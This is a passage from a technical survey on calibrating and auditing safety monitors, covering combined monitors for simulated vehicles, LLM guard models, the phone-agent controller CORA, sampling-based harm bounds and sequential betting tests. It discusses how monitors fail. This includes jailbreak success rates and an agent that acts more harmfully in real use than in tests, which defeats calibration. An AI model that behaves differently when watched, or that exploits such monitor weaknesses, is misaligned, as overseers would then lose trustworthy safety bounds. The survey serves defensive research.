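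The 0.25 comes from a shortcut in the proof. Neither output can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as their product. The proof uses only this fact, so it allows for both outputs being 0.5 when their product is 0.5, which is impossible because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

A tighter argument, which isn't in the paper, removes the gap. Under the same conditions, two perfect monitors satisfy

Pr(A₁ and A₂ | report = x) = (average of M₁) × (average of M₂),

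where both averages are over the cases with report x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these averages is at least the square of the average of √(M₁M₂). Since M₁M₂ is always x here, that square is x. For example, if the outputs are 0.5 and 1 in half of the cases and 1 and 0.5 in the rest, both averages are 0.75 and their product is 0.56, which is above the reported 0.5. Two perfect monitors therefore give a conservative product. For imperfect ones, the same argument gives a CCE of at most e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂. With errors of 0.05 each, that is just under 0.10, compared with 0.30 from the published formula.

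Multiplying the probabilities of two assumptions treats them as independent. When both assumptions must hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product more cautious, although Ruchkin and colleagues write that independence is conservative unless the assumptions share such a cause. If each assumption holds 95% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 95% of the time, while the product is only 0.9025. If they never fail together, both hold only 90% of the time, so the product is too high. A shared cause is dangerous in systems with backups, where safety requires only that at least one of two sensors works.

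The average of the two outputs has no comparable guarantee. If one monitor reports 1 and the other reports 0, the average is 0.5, although the chance that both assumptions hold is 0.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested several ways of combining monitors on two simulated systems. One was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes that the starting position and sensor noise lie in a region where the controller always succeeds, and that the car moves according to the equations for a gentle hill. In the simulations, however, the hill was as likely to be steeper as it was to be gentle. The 2,002 runs produced 196,449 readings.

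The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline to inspect it for cracks, and it counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading are in a region where the controller succeeds, and that the vehicle moves as its equations predict. Each run began with the vehicle heading towards the pipe and needing to turn sharply. A fin got stuck with a probability of one third, which limited the turn. The 194 runs produced 3,880 readings.

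In both systems, one monitor simulates many possible states, gives more weight to those that fit the observations, and reports the share of the weight in the proven region. The other checks whether the last few observations are consistent with the equations of motion. The product of their outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone. For the car, the product had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For the vehicle, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66.

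Conservatism was harder to achieve. The table shows the measured CCE for the chance that both assumptions hold, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into halves for calibration and testing:

| How the outputs are combined | Car, λ = 0.5 | Car, λ = 0.8 | Vehicle, λ = 0.5 | Vehicle, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | −0.076 |
| Product, squared | 0.204 | 0.197 | −0.038 | −0.162 |
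| Weighted average | 0.659 | 0.363 | 0.428 | 0.072 |
| Logistic regression on both outputs | 0.108 | −0.059 | 0.155 | −0.044 |

The CCE for safety itself was lower in every case, as the end-to-end theorem predicts. For the car's product, it was 0.180 with λ = 0.5 and 0.176 with λ = 0.8.

Weighting against overconfidence made the vehicle's product conservative but much less accurate, raising its ECE from 0.11 to 0.29. The estimate of the improvement in CCE is also imprecise, because there were only 194 runs. With λ = 0.5, the vehicle's CCE had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the splits.

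The same weighting barely changed the car's product. The monitor of the starting conditions became conservative, with its CCE falling from 0.152 to −0.002, but the CCE of the monitor of the car's motion fell only from 0.278 to 0.241. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the motion monitor's outputs had become more cautious on average, but those above 0.9 had become more overconfident. An S-curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a fit that lowers most outputs can also make the curve steeper and raise the highest ones. Squaring the product didn't help either, because it hardly changes values near 1 (0.97 becomes 0.94).

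Logistic regression, which learns from data how to combine the two outputs, became conservative in both systems, but it needs runs that record both monitors together and has no guarantee. The published guarantee for the product is also weak here. For λ = 0.5, the car's monitors had largest errors of 0.157 and 0.322. With these errors, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.50 on the CCE, more than twice the measured value.

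Because of the car's results, Ruchkin and colleagues called for calibration methods with conservative guarantees. They also suggested using these monitors for early warning rather than for the final decision on whether a system is safe.

### Bounding each monitor before combining them

The lower bounds from the earlier sections are an obvious answer to this call. Ruchkin and colleagues did not try them, but a short derivation shows when they would work. Replace each monitor's output with a lower bound, L₁ or L₂, on the chance that its assumption holds, and suppose that each bound is correct given both outputs:

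Pr(A₁ | M₁, M₂) ≥ L₁ and Pr(A₂ | M₁, M₂) ≥ L₂.

The first assumption then fails with probability at most 1 − L₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − L₂. By the union bound,

Pr(A₁ and A₂ | M₁, M₂) ≥ L₁ + L₂ − 1.

This holds for every pair of outputs, so it also holds on average over all pairs that lead to the same report. The combined monitor is therefore conservative, and by the end-to-end theorem it is conservative about safety too. The argument doesn't require the assumptions to be independent. If they are independent given both outputs, the product L₁ × L₂ is also a valid lower bound, and it is slightly higher:

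| Each monitor's bound | Sum minus one | Product, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9801 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9025 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Treating the assumptions as independent barely raises the combined probability bound when the bounds are near 1, as they must be for a safety monitor. The gain is larger when the bounds are lower or there are many assumptions. With ten assumptions bounded at 0.95 each, the combined bound is 0.50 without assuming independence and 0.60 when assuming it.

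The condition that each bound holds given both outputs is hard to meet, because calibrating a monitor on its own data makes its bound correct only given its own output. Suppose the first monitor gives a bound of 0.95 in 1,000 cases, and its assumption fails in 50 of them. The second monitor gives a bound of 0.95 in 500 of these cases and a low bound in the rest, and its assumption fails in 25 of the 500. Each bound is correct on its own. But if all 50 failures of the first assumption fall among the 500 cases where both bounds are high, that assumption holds in only 90% of those cases. If the 25 failures of the second assumption are in different cases, both assumptions hold in only 85% of the 500, although the combined bound is 0.90. This could happen if a fault that breaks the first assumption also makes the second monitor's readings look normal.

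To rule this out, the engineers need runs that record both monitors' outputs and whether each assumption held. If they sort each monitor's outputs into five bins, there are 25 pairs of bins with two bounds each. For all 50 bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each bound is allowed an error probability of 0.001. To show that an assumption holds at least 95% of the time, each pair of bins then needs 135 cases without a failure, or 3,375 cases in total if they are spread evenly.

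With such data, though, the engineers don't need to combine separate bounds. They could sort the cases into five bins by the product itself and count how often the system stayed safe in each bin. This takes only 90 cases per bin, or 450 in total, for the same bound of 0.95 and the same confidence. They also wouldn't need to find out whether each assumption held, which may be possible only in a simulator.

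Combining separate bounds is more useful when different teams have built and calibrated the monitors and nobody has enough joint runs. The engineers then have to assume that, given a monitor's own output, the chance that its assumption holds doesn't depend on the other monitor's output. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar assumption for the product rule. If the engineers' assumption is true, separate calibration sets are enough. Two monitors with five bins each need ten bounds, and a bound of 0.95 requires 104 cases in each bin with no failures, or 520 cases for each monitor.

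If that assumption is doubtful, separate bounds still limit how often the vehicle carries on when it shouldn't. Suppose it continues its mission only when both bounds are at least 0.95. Then

Pr(continues and an assumption fails) ≤ 0.05 × Pr(L₁ ≥ 0.95) + 0.05 × Pr(L₂ ≥ 0.95).

In the example with 1,000 cases, this gives 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, or 7.5% of all cases, which is exactly the share that failed. But the vehicle continues in only half of the cases, so 15% of its decisions to continue are wrong.

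The two case studies show how much the bounds depend on the amount of data. Readings from the same run are related, so it is cautious to count each run as one case. If half of the underwater vehicle's 194 runs are used for calibration and spread evenly over five bins, each bin has about 19 cases. Even with no failures, each monitor's bound would be only about 0.76, and the combined bound 0.51. With the same split, the car's 2,002 runs would give about 200 cases per bin, so with no failures each monitor's bound could reach 0.97 and the combined bound 0.95.

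## Monitors of language models and agents

Companies often run a guard model alongside a language model to label each prompt or response safe or unsafe. The probability that the guard model assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a monitor's report. Because this is a probability of harm, a cautious report here is at or above the true probability.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven held-out collections of prompts and responses. One of the 13 is their own LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the ECE for seven of the models, averaged over all seven collections and on two of them separately:

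| Guard model | Average | Harmless prompts (PHTest) | Mixed responses (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.266 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.127 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.070 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.235 | 0.120 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.064 | 0.424 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.258 | 0.654 | 0.176 |

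These probabilities are off by 9 to 26 percentage points on average, far too much for a decision that depends on the difference between 95% and 99%. Lek and colleagues report ECE, the Brier score, the log-loss and the share of cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, but none of these calibration measures shows the direction of the errors.

Two of the collections give some evidence about the direction of the errors. Every prompt in PHTest is harmless, so any error there is excessive caution. Error on PHTest makes up more than a third of Granite Guardian's total. On BeaverTails, ShieldGemma 2B ranks unsafe responses above safe ones fairly well, but its F1 score at the usual cutoff of 0.5 is only 0.25. F1 combines the share of harms caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Both results can be true only if the model catches roughly 15% of the unsafe responses. It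 gives the rest a probability of harm below 0.5, so most of its large error on BeaverTails probably comes from underestimating harm.

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is safe and then assuming that it is unsafe. Subtracting the safe log-likelihood from the unsafe one gives a score s, and the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This formula treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common. If only 1% of texts are unsafe and the likelihoods are accurate, a reported 50% should be 1%. Overstating the risk in this way is cautious, but it would cause far too many false alarms.

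Lek and colleagues do not prove a bound for any of these models. A company could still sort a guard model's scores into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each bin, since that method works with any score.

### Predicting how a response will end

A guard model that judges only the text written so far may raise the alarm too late. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead define the risk after k tokens (words or pieces of words) as

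C_k = Pr(the finished response is unsafe | prompt, first k tokens).

ProbGuard is a guard model that predicts the probability that a language model's partial response will end up unsafe. To estimate this probability for training, the language model finishes the response 16 times from the same point, and a judge model labels each result. The share labelled unsafe is the training target. ProbGuard learns to predict it from the prompt and the probabilities that the language model gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. In use, ProbGuard needs no extra samples.

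The researchers tested ProbGuard after ten tokens, with three language models and prompts from three safety datasets. Its ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.131 for the best of 13 alternatives. It had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations and the lowest Brier score in all nine. When ProbGuard could stop responses from Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, each of six known types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7% at 95% confidence.

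The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict the same quantity that the test measures, with the same judge. Most of the alternatives were built to classify text, not to predict how it will continue. The researchers did not test ProbGuard's calibration on ordinary traffic, which may differ from the prompts in safety datasets.

ProbGuard has no proven bound either. Its training targets are rough estimates, each based on 16 continuations. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 will be safe 85% of the time, and 16 safe continuations are compatible with a risk of up to 17% at 95% confidence. Training on many similar prompts averages out much of this noise, but nothing ensures that the remaining errors overestimate the risk.

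### Limiting an agent's harmful actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian assigns it a risk score based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. The phone executes the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

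Conformal risk control sets the threshold, counting each harmful action that would be executed as a loss of 1. If the next action is exchangeable with those in the calibration set, the chance that it is both harmful and executed is at most the chosen limit α. With 1,075 calibration actions and α = 5%, the threshold can allow at most 52 harmful ones.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits harmful executed actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. They describe a limit of 1% as meaning that, on average, no more than 1% of executed actions are harmful, but that share can be higher. If the limit α is 5% and the agent executes only half of its proposals, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful.

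The limit also applies to each step, not to a whole task. Tasks with 20 steps could average one harmful action each and still meet a 5% limit. If the steps were independent, 64% of such tasks would include at least one.

In one experiment with 1,075 held-out actions and a limit of 5%, the agent executed 90% of its proposals, and 2.42% of all proposals were both harmful and executed. About 26 of the 967 executed actions were therefore harmful. If the actions were independent and the threshold came from other data, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability that an executed action is harmful would be 3.7% at 95% confidence. This bound is closer to what a cautious user needs, because it applies to the actions that the phone carries out.

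Another experiment at the same threshold gave a harm rate of 5.67%, above the limit. The theorem covers only the Guardian's decision. The agent executed 93% of its proposals in this experiment, so the extra harm may come from actions that the Guardian rejected and the Diagnostician then allowed.

Feng and colleagues also created a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks. With CORA, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and executed, and 5.34% of the executed steps were harmful. The phone agent AutoGLM, without any controller, had a lower harm rate over all steps, 3.58%, but it executed only 44% of them, compared with 80% for CORA. AutoGLM's reported harm rate per executed step was higher, at 6.42%.

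Phone-Harm can't confirm the theorem because the researchers deliberately wrote its tasks separately from the calibration data. Also, steps within a task are related, so the calibration steps contain less information than the same number of independent steps. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task in the same part of the data, which stops information from leaking between calibration and testing but doesn't make the steps independent.

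### How many responses until an unsafe one

Some prompts produce an unsafe response only once in thousands of attempts. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, therefore compute a lower bound for each prompt on the number of responses a model will generate up to and including the first unsafe one. They aim for the bound to hold for 90% of prompts.

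Statisticians face a similar problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their survival times are "censored", meaning that only a minimum is known. Here the sampling budget plays the role of the end of the study. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the quantiles of T for each prompt, such as the number of responses that 90% of similar prompts would survive.
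2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, decide at random whether to test it. The probability of testing, π, depends on the prompt and is chosen to make good use of the budget.
3. For each selected prompt, generate responses up to a preset limit based on the predicted quantile, or until one is unsafe.
4. For each candidate quantile, estimate how often an unsafe response came too early. Each tested prompt counts 1/π times, to stand in for similar prompts that were not tested.
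5. Use the highest quantile for which this estimate, and the estimate for every lower quantile, is at most 10%.

The theorem is a PAC guarantee with a correction for the size of the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new prompts for which the bound is correct is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where α is the permitted error of 10%, n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight 1/π. With 20,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and every prompt tested, this guarantees 87% instead of 90%. If some prompts have only a one in ten chance of being tested, the guarantee falls to 72%.

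The prompts must be independent draws from one source, but successive responses to a prompt may depend on each other. The method can therefore be used for conversations in which earlier answers influence later ones, provided that the calibration runs follow the same process.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 half-finished sentences, which a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed. They generated about 30 million responses, roughly 25 million of them to train the quantile model. The bounds were correct for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

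The method can give a valid bound for a prompt that never produced an unsafe response, but a high bound requires many samples. Every bound in this experiment was below 2,400 responses, so showing that a prompt is safe a million times in a row would require a higher cap and far more sampling. The 90% is also an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and expecting 90% of those bounds to be correct, although these are the prompts a company would most like to exempt from further checks.

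Repeated sampling can also help a model find a correct answer. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) use Clopper–Pearson bounds to choose how many answers to sample so that at least one is usually correct, then filter out unreliable answers with conformal risk control. They claim a PAC guarantee for the two steps together, but the second step supports only a marginal guarantee. On trivia questions, one model's error rate was 8.9%, plus or minus 1.3 points, against a limit of 9.75%. If that spread is a standard deviation, about a quarter of the runs would have exceeded the limit, although small test sets may explain part of this. The guarantee limits how often correct answers are missed and does not cover harm.

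### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

All the guarantees so far depend on counting harms. For a rare disaster, this takes millions of cases, and few companies could accept the failures they would have to learn from. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose reasoning about harms that may never have happened.

The method starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works. Each has a prior probability and predicts the observations so far and the chance that a proposed action causes harm. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis as data come in. An ordinary Bayesian would average the predicted chance of harm over all hypotheses, but this average can be far too low if an unlikely hypothesis turns out to be true. The cautious alternative is to use the highest chance of harm predicted by any hypothesis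 that is still plausible.

To decide what counts as plausible, they use a theorem about the true hypothesis. If it is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth, at all times.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the truth. When the truth generates the data, the expected value of this reciprocal never rises. Because the reciprocal is also non-negative, Ville's inequality implies that the chance it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

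Suppose the user is willing to assume that the truth has a prior probability of at least p₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis with posterior ≥ δp₀.

The bound applies to a single action, holds at every moment, and doesn't require independent observations. Because it assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered, it can provide a guarantee that no distribution-free method can.

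Suppose there are two hypotheses about the coding agent. Under the first, with prior probability 0.9, 0.1% of its changes are harmful. Under the second, with prior probability 0.1, 5% are. With δ = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.1, a hypothesis remains plausible while its posterior is at least 0.005. If every change turns out harmless, the bound stays at 5% for the first 61 changes and drops to 0.1% after the 62nd. If the second hypothesis is true, the chance of 62 harmless changes in a row is about 4%, within the 5% that δ permits. In that case, the ordinary average starts at 0.59%, less than an eighth of the true risk.

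Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on their bounds in a simulated gambling problem. The agent chooses among the arms of a slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high, and the guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. They compared these guardrails with one that averages over the hypotheses and one given the true hypothesis. A computer can calculate the posterior exactly in a problem this small. A guardrail for a coding agent with access to a company's systems would have to rely on approximations, and the theorem doesn't cover their errors.

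The harder problem is choosing the prior. Suppose the agent is almost always harmless until its 1,000th change and always harmful after that. Neither hypothesis in the example allows for this, so after 999 changes the method would assign a probability close to 1 to the agent being safe. Adding the missing hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 doesn't help while p₀ is 0.1, because its posterior stays near 0.001 and the cutoff is 0.005. Lowering p₀ to 0.001 makes the bound take the hypothesis into account, and the guardrail then blocks the 1,000th change. But the agent could turn harmful at any other change. If each of these possibilities gets the same prior, the guardrail blocks every change, even when the agent is safe. The bound is useful only if the prior gives enough weight to the true hypothesis and little enough to the many false ones that predict harm and fit the data equally well.

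### When another model supplies the labels

Calibration needs labels, and 30 million responses are too many for people to label. Davidov and colleagues labeled theirs with a toxicity classifier. ProbGuard's targets come from a judge model, and Feng and colleagues scored much of their benchmark with another judge model. A bound computed from such labels applies to how often the classifier or judge labels a response harmful, which can differ from how often harm occurs.

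Suppose the company's top bin holds 500 calibration changes, all labelled harmless, which gives a lower bound of 0.989 when ten bins share an error probability of 5%. How much a 1% labelling error matters depends on what the 1% refers to. If the judge misses 1% of the harmful changes in that bin, the upper bound on harm rises from 1.05% to 1.06%, which hardly matters. But if 1% of all changes in the bin are harmful and labelled harmless, then

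Pr(harmless) ≥ 0.989 − 0.01 = 0.979.

The permitted risk has almost doubled, and no number of extra labels from the same judge can raise the guaranteed value above 0.99.

A judge with a low miss rate on a benchmark can still miss a large share of the harmful changes in the monitor's top bin. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 changes are harmful and the judge misses ten of them, or 1%. The monitor puts 20 of the harmful changes in its top bin because they look harmless. If the judge relies on similar clues, all ten of its misses could be among those 20. Its miss rate in the top bin would then be 50%, and the true harm rate there would be twice the labelled rate.

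The judges in these studies make errors of this size or larger. Huang and colleagues found that theirs missed 5.6% of unsafe responses in one dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If these rates were the same for all responses, a true risk of h would produce an average target of

0.058 + 0.886h.

ProbGuard's targets would then be too high for risks below about 51% and too low for risks above that. For example, a response certain to be unsafe would get a target of 94%. Feng and colleagues also instruct their judge, in two of its prompts, to answer "no harm" when the evidence is insufficient, which lowers the measured harm rate.

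People can check a random sample of the judge's labels. To show with 95% confidence that missed harms make up at most 1% of the top bin, they would have to examine 299 changes from that bin and find no missed harms. But 299 changes that people have found harmless already support a lower bound of 0.99 for that bin at the same confidence, without the judge's labels. The judge's labels are useful for training the monitor and choosing the bins, but a few hundred reliable labels are better for computing the bound than any number of doubtful ones.

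### When the monitored model changes

Bounds computed from one agent's calibration set are no longer guaranteed when the company switches to a new version of the agent, even if the monitor stays the same. Some monitors transfer to a new model better than others. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard only on outputs from Qwen3-8B and then applied it to two other language models. On one dataset, its ECE was 0.025 for the original model and 0.028 and 0.007 for the others. This is encouraging for average calibration, but a small average error on a new model doesn't provide a bound. A version of ProbGuard that read a model's internal activations couldn't be transferred.

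Adding a monitor can change the agent's behaviour too. When CORA rejects an action and prompts the agent to reconsider, the agent proposes its next action in a situation that may never occur in runs without a monitor. The company would need calibration runs with the complete system running, including the interventions.

A more serious problem arises if a model behaves differently when tested. Suppose the coding agent makes harmful changes 0.1% of the time in test runs and 3% in real use. More test runs would bring the lower bound closer to 0.999, while the true frequency of harmless changes in real use remains 0.97. The calibration cases must then come from real use, and the agent must not be able to tell which of its changes people will later label.

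The Bayesian bound also has this problem. The hypotheses that an agent is always safe and that it is safe only during tests predict the same test results. If the first is 99 times as probable as the second before testing, it is still 99 times as probable after a million tests.

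## Checking the bound and keeping it valid in use

A bound computed from a calibration set may be wrong because the sample was unlucky, an assumption failed, or conditions have since changed. A company that relies on such a bound needs to check it on fresh cases before putting the monitor into service, and keep checking it while the monitor runs.

Measuring the CCE on fresh cases, as Ruchkin and colleagues do, is the obvious audit, but the result is usually too high because it is the largest of several noisy gaps. For example, suppose a monitor is exactly right, so its true CCE is 0, and the audit uses ten bins of 100 fresh cases each, with a frequency of about 0.95 in every bin. Each bin should have five failures, but some have more by chance. The worst bin has 8.6 on average, so the measured CCE averages 3.6 percentage points, and it is above zero in 99% of audits.

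Even if the monitor reported 0.93 in every bin, two points below the true probability, the measured CCE would be positive in 75% of audits. With 1,000 cases per bin, the average exaggeration is still 1.1 points. The CCE of 0.20 measured for the underwater vehicle came from only 97 test runs, so some of it may be noise of this kind.

### Testing each bin

A binomial test allows for the noise. For a bin with n cases, k failures and an average report of p, the auditor computes

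Pr(at least k failures in n cases, if each fails with probability 1 − p).

If this probability is below α/K, where K is the number of bins, the auditor flags the bin as overconfident. By the union bound, a monitor that is conservative in every bin gets a flag in at most a fraction α of audits. With ten bins, 100 cases per bin, p = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the auditor flags a bin if it has at least 12 failures. The test remains valid when the reports within a bin differ, because for a given average, differences between the failure probabilities make such high counts less likely.

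Passing this test is weak evidence that the monitor is conservative. If the true frequency in a bin is 0.90 instead of the reported 0.95, the test flags that bin only 30% of the time. To show that the monitor is conservative, an auditor has to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the fresh cases and require it to be at least p. With ten bins, 100 cases per bin are too few even if none are failures. With 500 cases, the bin can have up to 12 failures. It is then likely to pass only if its true frequency is well above the reported one. A bin with a true frequency of 0.98 passes 79% of the time, but one at exactly 0.95 almost never does.

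### Counting runs instead of readings

These tests assume independent cases, but readings from the same run are not independent. If the mountain-car study had had no failures, its 2,002 runs would have bounded the failure rate at 0.15% with 95% confidence. Treating its 196,449 readings as independent would have given a bound of 0.0015%, which is about a hundred times too low if all the readings in a run succeed or fail together, as they may when they share a hill and sensor faults.

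Survey statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With 98 readings per run and ρ = 0.1, the 196,449 readings are equivalent to about 18,300 independent ones. But this correction has no guarantee, and nobody can estimate ρ from data that contain no failures.

Counting runs is safer than counting readings. The auditor can draw one reading at random from each run and apply the binomial bound to those readings, which limits the failure rate for a random reading from a random run. Or the auditor can count a run as a failure if any of its readings failed, which limits the chance that a run contains a failure. Runs can be related too. If the 2,002 runs took place on 40 days and whether the car fails depends on the weather, it is safer to count days, and 40 days without a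 failure give a looser bound of 7.2%.

### When conditions change

Cases in use rarely come from exactly the same source as the calibration cases, but a limit on the difference gives a simple correction. Let a case be an input together with its outcome, and assume that within a bin no case is more than Γ times as likely in use as in calibration. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful cases then gives

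Pr(harmful in use) ≤ Γ × Pr(harmful in calibration).

At Γ = 3, a failure bound of 1.2% becomes 3.6%. If no case becomes more than three times as likely relative to any other, the odds of failure can at most triple, and the 1.2% bound becomes 3.5%.

The company has to assume a value for Γ and can easily choose one that is too low. A kind of failure that could not occur during calibration makes Γ infinite. Γ also depends on the mix of changes within the bin. If a new version of the coding agent makes fewer high-scoring ordinary changes, database migrations become a larger share of the top bin even if their number stays the same.

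When the company can measure the shift, it can reweight the calibration cases to match the new mix. Suppose the top bin held 1,000 calibration changes. Ten were migrations, all harmless, and five of the other 990 changes were harmful. If migrations now make up 10% of the bin, each migration gets a weight of 10 and every other change a weight of 0.91, so the estimated harm rate falls from 0.50% to 0.45%.

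That estimate relies heavily on ten migrations, which are too few to bound their harm rate tightly. With 97.5% confidence for each group, the harm rate is at most 30.8% for migrations and 1.17% for other changes. Together, these bounds put the harm rate in the new mix at no more than 4.1%, with 95% confidence. The Γ correction, which ignores where the failures occurred, would give a bound of 10.5%.

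Reweighting by type of input also assumes that the risk within each type hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that real shifts meet this assumption. In medical diagnosis, a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. They add that guarantees based on weights typically become vacuous when the weights have no upper limit, which happens when the old data don't cover all the new cases.

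### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require anyone to describe the shift. It makes the system more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious otherwise. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, discuss a later version for general losses, which also suits the coding agent. Let ψ be the level of caution, where the monitor accepts every change at 0 or below and blocks every change at 1 or above. After each change,

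new ψ = ψ + γ(z − ε),

where z is 1 if the monitor accepted a harmful change and 0 otherwise, ε is the target rate and γ is the step size. Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

average of z = ε + (final ψ − initial ψ) / (γT).

The monitor accepts no changes once its caution ψ reaches 1, so ψ can never rise above 1 + γ. If γ = 0.01 and ψ starts at 0.5, the share of changes that are both accepted and harmful exceeds the target by at most 51/T over T changes. With a 5% target and 10,000 changes, that share is at most 5.51%, whatever the agent does.

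This guarantee covers the long-run error rate, not the next change. Under the same settings, 1,000 harmless changes in a row lower ψ from 0.5 to 0, and the monitor then accepts everything. If the agent then starts making harmful changes, the monitor accepts 53 in a row before ψ returns to 0.5. The average error rate is still about 5%, so the guarantee holds. The method suits companies whose errors are frequent and minor, but not those that can't tolerate a cluster of serious errors.

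### Betting against the claimed bound

If a company repeats the binomial test every day to check whether a bound still holds, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with an ordinary 90% lower bound, recomputed as outcomes arrive. At any one sample size the bound is too high about 10% of the time, but the chance that it has been too high at some point soon exceeds 10%. Dividing α among all the tests fixes this, but it then takes longer to detect that a bound has stopped holding.

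A betting test allows the company to look after every case. Let u be the claimed upper bound on the failure rate, and start with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each case, multiply the wealth by

1 + λ(F − u),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The stake λ can be anything from 0 up to 1/u, as long as the auditor chooses it before seeing the outcome. Reject the claim when the wealth reaches 1/α.

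If the claim is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen so far, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1, even for someone who stops as soon as their wealth reaches 1/α. The chance of ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α, since a higher chance would make that person's expected wealth greater than 1.

For example, let the claimed bound be 1%, with λ = 4 and α = 0.05. A harmless change multiplies the wealth by 0.96 and a harmful one by 4.96, and the auditor rejects the claim at 20:

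| Changes | Outcome | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | harmless | 0.69 |
| 10 | harmful | 3.43 |
| 11 to 24 | harmless | 1.94 |
| 25 | harmful | 9.62 |
| 26 to 39 | harmless | 5.43 |
| 40 | harmful | 26.9 |

The auditor rejects the claim after the 40th change. A binomial test planned in advance for exactly 40 changes would give stronger evidence from the same data, with a p-value of 0.0075 instead of 1/26.9, or 0.037. The auditor's test gives weaker evidence because it has to remain valid no matter when the auditor stops.

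The best stake depends on the true failure rate. If the rate is 5%, a stake of 4 leads to rejection after roughly 73 changes. If it is 2%, a stake of 4 tends to reduce the wealth, and the best stake, about 1, leads to rejection after roughly 770 changes. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the stake as they go. They raise it when the average loss so far exceeds the claimed bound and set it to zero when it doesn't, so a long run of harmless changes doesn't reduce the wealth. With a fixed stake of 4, 100 harmless changes reduce the wealth to 0.017, and it then takes at least five harmful ones to reach 20.

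They tested this on image classifiers and on a model of wear in ship turbines. One classifier labelled land use in satellite images that became steadily more recent than its training data. A plain running average of the losses followed the true risk closely in the image tests but raised false alarms. The betting test kept its false-alarm guarantee, and on the satellite images it was the fastest method to do so. The guarantee covers one claim at a time, so a company that tests ten bins and wants a 5% limit on false alarms overall should wait until the wealth in one of the bins reaches 200 before raising an alarm.

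Cases don't have to be independent, but each case's failure probability must stay at or below u given everything seen so far. Successive readings from one run don't meet this condition, because once a vehicle has left its safe region, the next readings are likely to fail too. The wealth then multiplies several times for one incident, so the auditor should bet once per run.

The stake can also depend on the case. An auditor who suspects overconfidence in predictions for migrations can bet only on those, and so detect a problem that a test of all changes would average out. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops this idea for quantile forecasts and shows that calibration given a set of features is stricter than calibration overall.

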